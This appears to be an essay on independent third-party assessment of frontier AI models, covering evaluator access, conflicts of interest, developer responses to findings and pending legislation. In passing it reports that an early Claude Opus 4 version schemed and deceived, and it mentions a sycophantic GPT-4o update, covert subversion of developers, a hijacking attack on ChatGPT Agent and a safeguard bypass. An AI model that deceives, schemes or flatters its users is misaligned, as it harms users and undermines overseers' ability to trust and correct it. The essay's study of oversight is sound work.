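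Four reviews are too few to estimate the reversal rate reliably. Even in a random sample of four, finding no reversals would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 50%. The same assessor also did all four reviews, on the same company, and two pairs of them concern much the same question, so they provide less evidence than four independent reviews would.

Published checks are not a random sample. A developer that expects a harsh verdict can decline to invite assessors, and one that receives a harsh verdict may be able to delay publication or limit what is published. Both would make outside reviews look more favourable than they should. Assessors and journalists have the opposite bias, since disagreements get more attention than confirmations. Suppose four of 40 outside checks overturn the developer's conclusion. If three of those four become public, along with 12 of the other 36,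 the published reversal rate will be 20%, when the true rate is 10%. If only one of the four becomes public, the published rate will be about 8%. Outsiders don't know how many checks have gone unpublished, so they have no good way to correct for these biases.

How inside access changed the assessors' own views may be a better indication of what it adds. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question closely, had forecast a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR came away thinking the speed-up was about 2 times. Well-informed outsiders relying on public evidence had therefore expected a noticeably smaller speed-up than they would have with access to Anthropic's data, even though Anthropic's own private estimate was close to METR's.

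That suggests METR's access did more to correct what the public had been told on this question than what Anthropic believed. It also suggests that an outside check would matter even if developers always estimated their models' capabilities correctly, as long as they choose which parts of the estimate to publish. The case is weaker evidence about whether developers miss hazards, because METR was measuring the pace of research, which Anthropic's staff were already studying closely. An assessor looking for a dangerous capability that the developer had never thought to test for might find something nobody at the company knew.

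## The access, time and independence that third parties get

A third-party assessment is worth more than the developer's own only if the assessor has enough time and access to find a problem, and little to lose by reporting it. METR had eleven weeks to study the pace of research inside Anthropic, while SecureBio had four working days to test GPT-6 Astra for biological risks, so the two assessments don't deserve equal weight.

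### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and SecureBio had agreed on five business days of testing before Astra's public release. NPR, citing SecureBio's disclosure, reports that the nonprofit received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

Short tests seem fairly common. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expects this to get worse.

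Automated tests fit into four days, but full red teaming and uplift studies may not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous help in 2% of red-teaming sessions, and an assessor's specialists can run five sessions a day. They would have a 33% chance of seeing such help at least once in four days, and an 87% chance in 20 days. Rushed testing therefore tends to miss hazards, and the resulting report will usually look reassuring.

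OpenAI says it lets outside teams apply their own methods, but that freedom is worth less when the slower methods don't fit.

Assessors also face a trade-off between time and realism. SecureBio tries to test versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, and also asks for versions without safety filters. The final version exists only shortly before release, so an assessor who waits for it has less time. A sensible compromise would be to do most of the testing on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

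Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An assessor that turns down four days of testing may get no time at all, and the developer can release the model anyway. Kokotajlo wants the law to require third-party evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. A legal minimum would also help developers that are willing to allow more time if their rivals have to do the same.

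### What assessors disclose under AEF-1

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations. SecureBio helped to develop the standard and has published an account of how it follows each of the main parts:

- On access, it discloses which versions of the model it tested, and whether it had too little access to judge any important risk.
- On conflicts of interest, it discloses any funding for the assessment and other relevant ties. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.
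- On autonomy, it chooses the methods and controls its own public report. The developer sees the report in advance and can identify confidential business information.
- On methods, it lists the tests, tools and settings, and explains how any shortage of time or access affected its judgement.
- On sensitive information, it says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. Developers cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable.

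The standard did not give SecureBio more time with Astra, but readers of the disclosure at least know that the test was short and can give its results less weight.

AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have drawn more criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires an assessor to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but does not expressly stop the competitor from controlling the assessor. Donors to an assessor can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

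Most of these gaps look fixable. For example, the Forum could add a cooling-off period for former employees and ask about job offers. Bak-Coleman's other objection, that an assessor that wants to test the next model has a reason to be lenient with this one, is harder to answer. Disclosure can warn readers about that pressure but can't remove it while the developer chooses whom to invite.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

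An embedded evaluator can start work before a model is finished, so embedding could relieve much of the time pressure. The formal agreements are fairly new. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier Alignment Forum post, said that METR had piloted informal evaluations with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to its own risk teams'. Anthropic staff can share information with them much as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI signed its agreements with four organisations a month later. The table takes Anthropic's terms from Infobae and Reuters, and OpenAI's from the announcements quoted by thezvi, from ITPro's *OpenAI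 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Agreement | Scope | Duration | What the developer can redact | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Not stated | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Its own findings, with no veto by Anthropic |
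| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a further test of its monitoring, agreed in principle | First phase covers one training run | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction |
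| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not stated | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses, though it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| OpenAI and Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss or could do better | Not stated | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is broader than OpenAI's with Apollo, and METR has more freedom to decide what matters. OpenAI has brought in more organisations with different specialities, so they are less likely to all miss the same thing. A narrow assignment can make it easier to tell whether the assessor has answered the question. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and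 that Apollo can study only the agreed claims, models and periods.

OpenAI's four agreements mostly concern how models behave during training and internal use, and whether safeguards work. They would add little to a capability estimate made just before release, which SecureBio's short test was meant to check. Even with excellent embedded evaluators, OpenAI could still give outside biologists four days with its next model.

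Most of Anthropic's assessors also have less access than METR. The company has three tiers of access. Assessors in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Only METR is in the top tier, although Anthropic had announced in September that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access.

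SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The approval requirement is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's policy of controlling its own public reports. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share details when they really matter. Anthropic also keeps the six evaluators' work separate from other METR staff. This caution has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key to public models, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

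Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

### Conversations with employees

Employees can tell an assessor things that are left out of system cards. For instance, an assessor who saw only the test scores for the sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably have missed the expert testers' doubts about it.

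Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to OpenAI employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of the four has access to Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

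OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step but believes that a truly independent assessment requires the same access as employees, including to records the developer might prefer to hide (TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*).

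Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This should stop Apollo from publishing office rumours as fact. However, when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that an employee has talked, and managers might guess who if few people knew the information. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

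### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

An assessor also learns less if employees think that talking to outsiders could get them fired. OpenAI said on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information in violation of company policies. According to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, this included work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety.

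Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted by Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

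Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter, the three fired researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model.

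OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company said it had not dismissed the three for raising concerns and never dismisses anyone for that. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations and that it remained committed to embedded assessors.

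Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was right to fire the three safety researchers, because it has not published its evidence and the researchers cannot easily rebut an accusation that nobody has spelled out. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but that mostly reflects OpenAI's reputation. The company may have had a good reason that it cannot disclose.

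Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, which is evidence against a complete withdrawal, but Korbak still thought the terms showed that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

Whoever is right, the remaining employees have reason to be careful about what they tell METR. Their caution could reduce what METR learns even if OpenAI gives it every document it asks for. OpenAI could limit this effect by stating in writing what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

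### What redaction leaves to trust

Readers who cannot see the evidence behind a redacted report have to rely on the assessor's competence and honesty.

Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, as in the earlier worked example, and two assessors each correctly call 95% of harmless models safe. The strict assessor also calls 10% of dangerous models safe, while the accommodating one calls 50% of them safe. A model that the strict assessor calls safe then has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 12% for one that the accommodating assessor calls safe. Both assessors might publish the same conclusion, and a reader who can't see the evidence has little way to tell which kind wrote it. Independence therefore matters more when more of a report is redacted.

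Developers also influenced what readers saw of METR's earlier work in other ways. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public version. In its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) tried to indicate where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, which helps readers see where they are relying on METR's word. But in its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

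Anthropic's October terms are better in this respect because METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research pace did not test those terms. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the study was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme and had begun well before the programme did.

A second assessor could also read the full report and tell the public whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Readers would then no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgement, and competitors would learn nothing more as long as the second assessor kept the confidential details to itself.

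### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluations useful now that leading AI companies have promised outsiders access. Access gives an assessor the opportunity to find evidence, but readers learn something only if the assessor runs a check whose result could have been bad for the developer.

Apollo, for example, will assess the claim, among others, that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion, meaning covert action against their developers, during internal use. Suppose Apollo examined 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts. The true rate could still be about one in 1,000, so a million sessions might contain 1,000 attempts. If OpenAI had picked the sessions, Apollo could conclude much less about the rest, however many it read.

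John Steidley, Palisade's chief of staff, has explained that an assessor needs access to the training data to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Without the data, the assessor can't rule out that a good score only reflects practice on the test. An assessor who has the data must still search it for the test.

More access can make a weak assessment look stronger than it is. A report by six people who spent four months inside OpenAI will sound authoritative, but readers should still ask what they looked for, how much they examined, and what result would have changed their minds.

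### Ties between assessors and developers

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also works with a different part of Anthropic to get more businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged this potential conflict of interest. A harsh report on Claude could make Claude harder to sell to Accenture's own clients, though Accenture might do an honest job anyway because it has a reputation to protect.

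Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the price shows how much a friendly relationship with OpenAI might be worth. Thezvi thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work. It may be very useful to OpenAI's researchers, but it is not much of an outside check.

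METR takes no direct payment from AI companies or their employees, but has disclosed other ties. It gets access to non-public models and some free computing power, and says both give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

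METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and an assessor that disclosed nothing could easily have worse ones. A complete ban on personal ties might leave too few competent assessors. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. It seems more practical to keep people with close ties out of the final judgement but let them explain how a model works.

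### Who pays

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That should make it easier for METR to publish an unwelcome finding. Smaller assessors may depend more on the companies they test. SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no funding for other assessments.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Each leading AI company would pay in a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. For a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

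Even a $10 million contribution would pay for ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, so the cost looks manageable. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could help start the fund. The nonprofit would therefore need enough independence to appoint assessors the developers disliked.

A pooled fund would not remove every conflict of interest. METR's main incentive to stay on good terms with developers is access, not fees, and a developer could still refuse to admit the assessor the fund chose. For the plan to work, companies would have to promise in advance to accept the fund's choices, or be required to by law.

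### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some of the best evidence that these arrangements matter. Many industrial plants there had to commission pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's regulator to try a different system at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

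At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians re-checked some of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The remaining plants kept the old system for comparison.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. The researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

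This is strong evidence that auditors can produce badly misleading reports when the companies they inspect choose and pay them, and that different incentives can largely fix the problem. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any one change, because the researchers introduced several together.

The Gujarat comparison fits AI best where an assessor depends on a developer for money or repeat business. It fits METR less well, because METR does not take fees from developers. A technician can also measure a chimney's emissions again and get a reasonably clear answer, whereas a second AI assessor might disagree with an honest first one because it used a better harness. Gujarat's reforms made auditors more honest, but similar reforms would not by themselves make an AI assessor better at elicitation.

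Random assignment would also be difficult with so few qualified AI assessors, but re-checks look easier to copy. If an assessor had softened five results and a second team reran a random fifth of the assessor's tests, there would be a 67% chance that the rerun included at least one of the five. The first team would need to keep its prompts, settings and transcripts, which it should do anyway.

The fall in emissions is the hardest result to apply to AI. A regulator could punish plants for breaking a legal limit, while an AI developer that crosses its own capability threshold may only have broken its own policy.

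### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluation on 18 September 2026, before either developer had announced its terms with METR. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, whose doubts about testing before release evidently did not stop him from wanting outsiders inside the companies. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which stand to benefit from the letter's demands. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five:

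1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and control what they write. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and redactions should be time-limited and serve only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
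4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' data.

Accenture would probably fail the first condition if its other work with Anthropic counts as significant. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth, but Anthropic also withholds its model architecture and legally privileged information. OpenAI does better on the second because it has signed with four organisations, but it falls well short of the fifth because it restricts conversations with staff.

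The fourth condition is the hardest to secure in a contract, because a developer can retaliate by not inviting an assessor back, without suing anyone or cutting off payment. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and the first phase of METR's work at OpenAI covers a single training run, so both could soon need OpenAI's permission to continue.

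## Whether third-party findings change what developers do

Even when an assessor has good access and no conflicts of interest, finding a serious problem prevents harm only if the developer then fixes it, restricts the model or delays its release, either by choice or because a government requires it. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that developers are meant to test a model, fix what they find, and test again before deciding whether to release it.

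### What happened to 179 serious findings

Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that developers act on what outsiders find. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, appeared on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed the findings down in stages:

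| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own public frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86%) |

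A response counted if the company documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) received such a response.

Judging hazards by the developers' own frameworks seems fair, since a company can't easily reply that it never claimed to manage the problem. But those frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks, so the study is probably more informative about misuse and loss of control than about misapplication, such as a model giving accountants wrong answers.

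If the true response rate were 14%, third-party testing would be much less valuable than it looked earlier. In the worked example, a second test with independent errors caught 42 of the 60 dangerous models that developers had missed, and the developers acted on all 42 findings. If they acted on only 14% of those findings, they would stop about six of the 60 models and release the other 54 with ordinary safeguards. At $300,000 a test, the testing would cost about $40 million for each dangerous model stopped, up from $5.6 million.

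Governments did not make up for the lack of company responses. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### What the public record leaves out

The 14% includes only documented responses, and developers may have fixed many problems without documenting it. Assessors usually tell the developer what they found before they publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that evaluators will share their full findings with the developer's staff before publication, as METR did in its pilots. The paper also discusses the option of disclosing only that a review took place, with its purpose and dates. A developer could then fix everything the review uncovered without those fixes appearing in a count of public responses.

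A developer might announce a new safeguard without mentioning who prompted it. It may have legal reasons for keeping quiet, or may not want to tell attackers where the weakness was. Sometimes its own staff have found the same problem, so it sees no reason to credit anyone else.

The study does not include unpublished findings, and their absence could bias the result in either direction. An assessor whose finding led to a quick private fix may have little reason to publish it, which would make developers look less responsive than they are. A developer that ignores a finding and keeps it out of the public report would look better than it should. Even government institutes can take a long time to publish. The UK AI Security Institute released its first public analysis of trends in its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, after two years of testing.

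Developers also had little time to respond to the most recent findings. A developer that learned of a problem in August 2026 had at most about three months to fix it and announce the fix before the study appeared.

Developers would have acted on more than half of the 179 findings if they had made undocumented fixes in at least 65 of the cases, or 42%, that the researchers counted as lacking a response. That is quite possible, so the study shows only that outsiders usually can't tell whether developers act on serious findings, not that developers ignore most of them.

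The 25 documented responses may also overstate the effect of third parties. A company can credit an assessor for a change it already planned to make, and the study's definition does not require anyone to check that the fix worked. Judging whether a response is "proportionate" is partly subjective, and Casper also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for more outside scrutiny. The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify.

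Researchers could learn more by asking the companies. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, has the same weakness and acknowledges that relying on public documents probably led it to underestimate what companies do. Its researchers invited the 178 companies for which they had contact details to correct the record. A developer that disputes the Belfer study's 86% figure could likewise list the findings it acted on and what it changed. None of the leading developers appears to have replied publicly so far. OpenAI had said a year earlier that it uses third-party assessments to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots, but this general statement doesn't show what happened to any particular finding.

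### Findings that developers acted on

In 2025 the American institute CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that, combined with a way of hijacking the agent, could have let an attacker control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said that it fixed the flaws within one business day, and it publicly credited CAISI. A developer could hardly respond better, but these flaws were unusually easy to act on because CAISI could demonstrate the attack and OpenAI could fix them quickly without giving up any revenue.

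Also in 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, which schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and released a later version with mitigations. But it also said its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in similar early versions, so it might have fixed the problem without Apollo. In that case, Apollo's main contribution was to confirm the problem and make it public.

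The Amazon researchers' bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards led to the model's suspension and to a new classifier as a fix. Because the government intervened, it is unusually clear that the finding changed what happened. If Anthropic was right about what weaker models could do, though, the response was an overreaction.

All three findings were about safeguards or behaviour. None shows a third party persuading a developer that its capability estimate was too low, and so leading it to delay a release or reclassify a model as above a capability threshold. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of its own tests. Outsiders may have changed capability estimates in private, but the clearest public successes involve flaws that an assessor can demonstrate and an engineer can repair. Developers have more room to disagree about a capability estimate than about such a flaw, and they usually have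 to give up more if they accept it.

### Who has to answer a finding

An assessor's report can go unanswered because nobody is responsible for answering it. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. If a framework doesn't say who decides what to do about an adverse finding, the launch team may go ahead with the release without a decision on it.

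Brundage and colleagues want auditors to send full, unredacted reports to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly proposes that the company and a public oversight body both receive the full findings, so that the oversight body can hold the company to any corrective action. The public would get a shorter statement of the assessment's scope, overall result and limitations.

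The timing could follow software security, where researchers who find a vulnerability commonly give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish. An AI developer could have the same period to report whether it has fixed a problem, disputes it, or accepts the risk, and why. The assessor would then retest any fix. Confidential details could stay in the full report. A later version of the Belfer study could count these responses directly.

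### What the law requires

Most current laws on frontier AI require a developer to describe its safety work, and few require an outsider to check it.

The European Union comes closest to requiring third-party assessment before release. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, but the Code makes two exceptions:

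- The developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- It can also go ahead if it searched early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer decides whether the first exception applies, so its own estimate can again determine how much scrutiny a model gets. The Code limits this by requiring that the new model score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, so the exception should mostly cover smaller models and minor updates. The second exception could matter more while qualified assessors are scarce. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A developer can also decline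 to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

The main regulatory model in the United States is California's SB 53, passed in 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the developers' claims. A large developer must publish a framework that covers its use of third parties and report, with each new model, how far third-party evaluators were involved. It can apparently comply by reporting that none were involved. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

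SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding, because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer promises in its framework to have outside testing before every major release, it could be fined for skipping a test. But it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same approach. Illinois' SB 315 goes further and requires annual audits from 2028, but it doesn't make release conditional on an assessment. Because the audits are not tied to releases, a developer that released a model every two months could release about six between audits.

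The table compares the European, Californian and New York rules with the proposed federal FRONTIER Act.

| Law or bill | Duty | Who assesses | When | Maximum penalty | Must a third party assess the model before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluate models for systemic risks | The developer and independent evaluators | Before release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions |
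| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | The developer | By the time of release | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The developer | From January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass it to an auditor to check compliance | An independent auditor | Annually | $1 million per violation per day | No |
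| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Submit to checks on whether safeguards are adequate | A licensed verification organisation | Continuously | $1 million per violation per day | No |

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with the assessors. SB 813 originally proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. Developers could still have released models without certification. The legal protection would have made certification attractive, but it also raises the Center for Democracy and Technology's worry that a weak certificate could leave injured people worse off. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. This might improve audits, but it would not oblige developers to commission them.

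Developers can also face legal action after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A successful lawsuit could give developers a strong reason to act on future warnings, but a court can only consider a release or incident that has already happened.

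### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act would demand more from outside assessors than SB 53 does. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would require annual audits of frontier model developers that have revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time.

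The annual auditor would check whether a developer follows its own framework. The IVO would judge something more important, whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they mitigate catastrophic risk so that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Catastrophic risk covers incidents such as an attack with an AI-assisted weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

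The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also give IVOs a reason to follow up on their findings. To get a licence, an organisation would have to explain how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer has taken it. It could lose the licence if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This should encourage IVOs to put clear recommendations in writing, which would create the kind of record that the Belfer researchers could seldom find. IVOs might also recommend every precaution they can think of to protect themselves.

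An IVO could not block a release itself. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Each violation could cost $10 million a day. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

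A developer could normally release a model while the IVO was still examining it, and the government would have to act to stop the release. This process suits an obvious emergency better than an uncertain capability estimate. Suppose an IVO thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model exceeds a biological weapons threshold. The IVO might reasonably want another month of testing, but it would struggle to call the danger "present or impending", which is how the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk.

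The bill would also override state rules on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so Illinois might never enforce its audit requirement. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the bill, welcomed a uniform standard in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Developers would gain from a single set of rules, but states could no longer set stricter ones if the federal audits proved too weak.

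Congress is unlikely to settle the question soon. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and as of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no progress beyond referral to two committees. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes.

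### Drugs and aircraft

Other industries show how release can depend on outside approval. Freedman and Hadfield point out that drug companies don't have the final say on whether their clinical trials are good enough, and Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly.

Drug companies run most of their own trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence. If the FDA finds serious gaps, it sends the company a list of deficiencies, and the company can't sell the drug until it has dealt with them. An AI developer that ignores an assessor's findings usually risks only bad publicity, and not even that if the findings stay private. The important difference is that the FDA can withhold permission to sell, and an organisation with that power doesn't need to run the tests itself.

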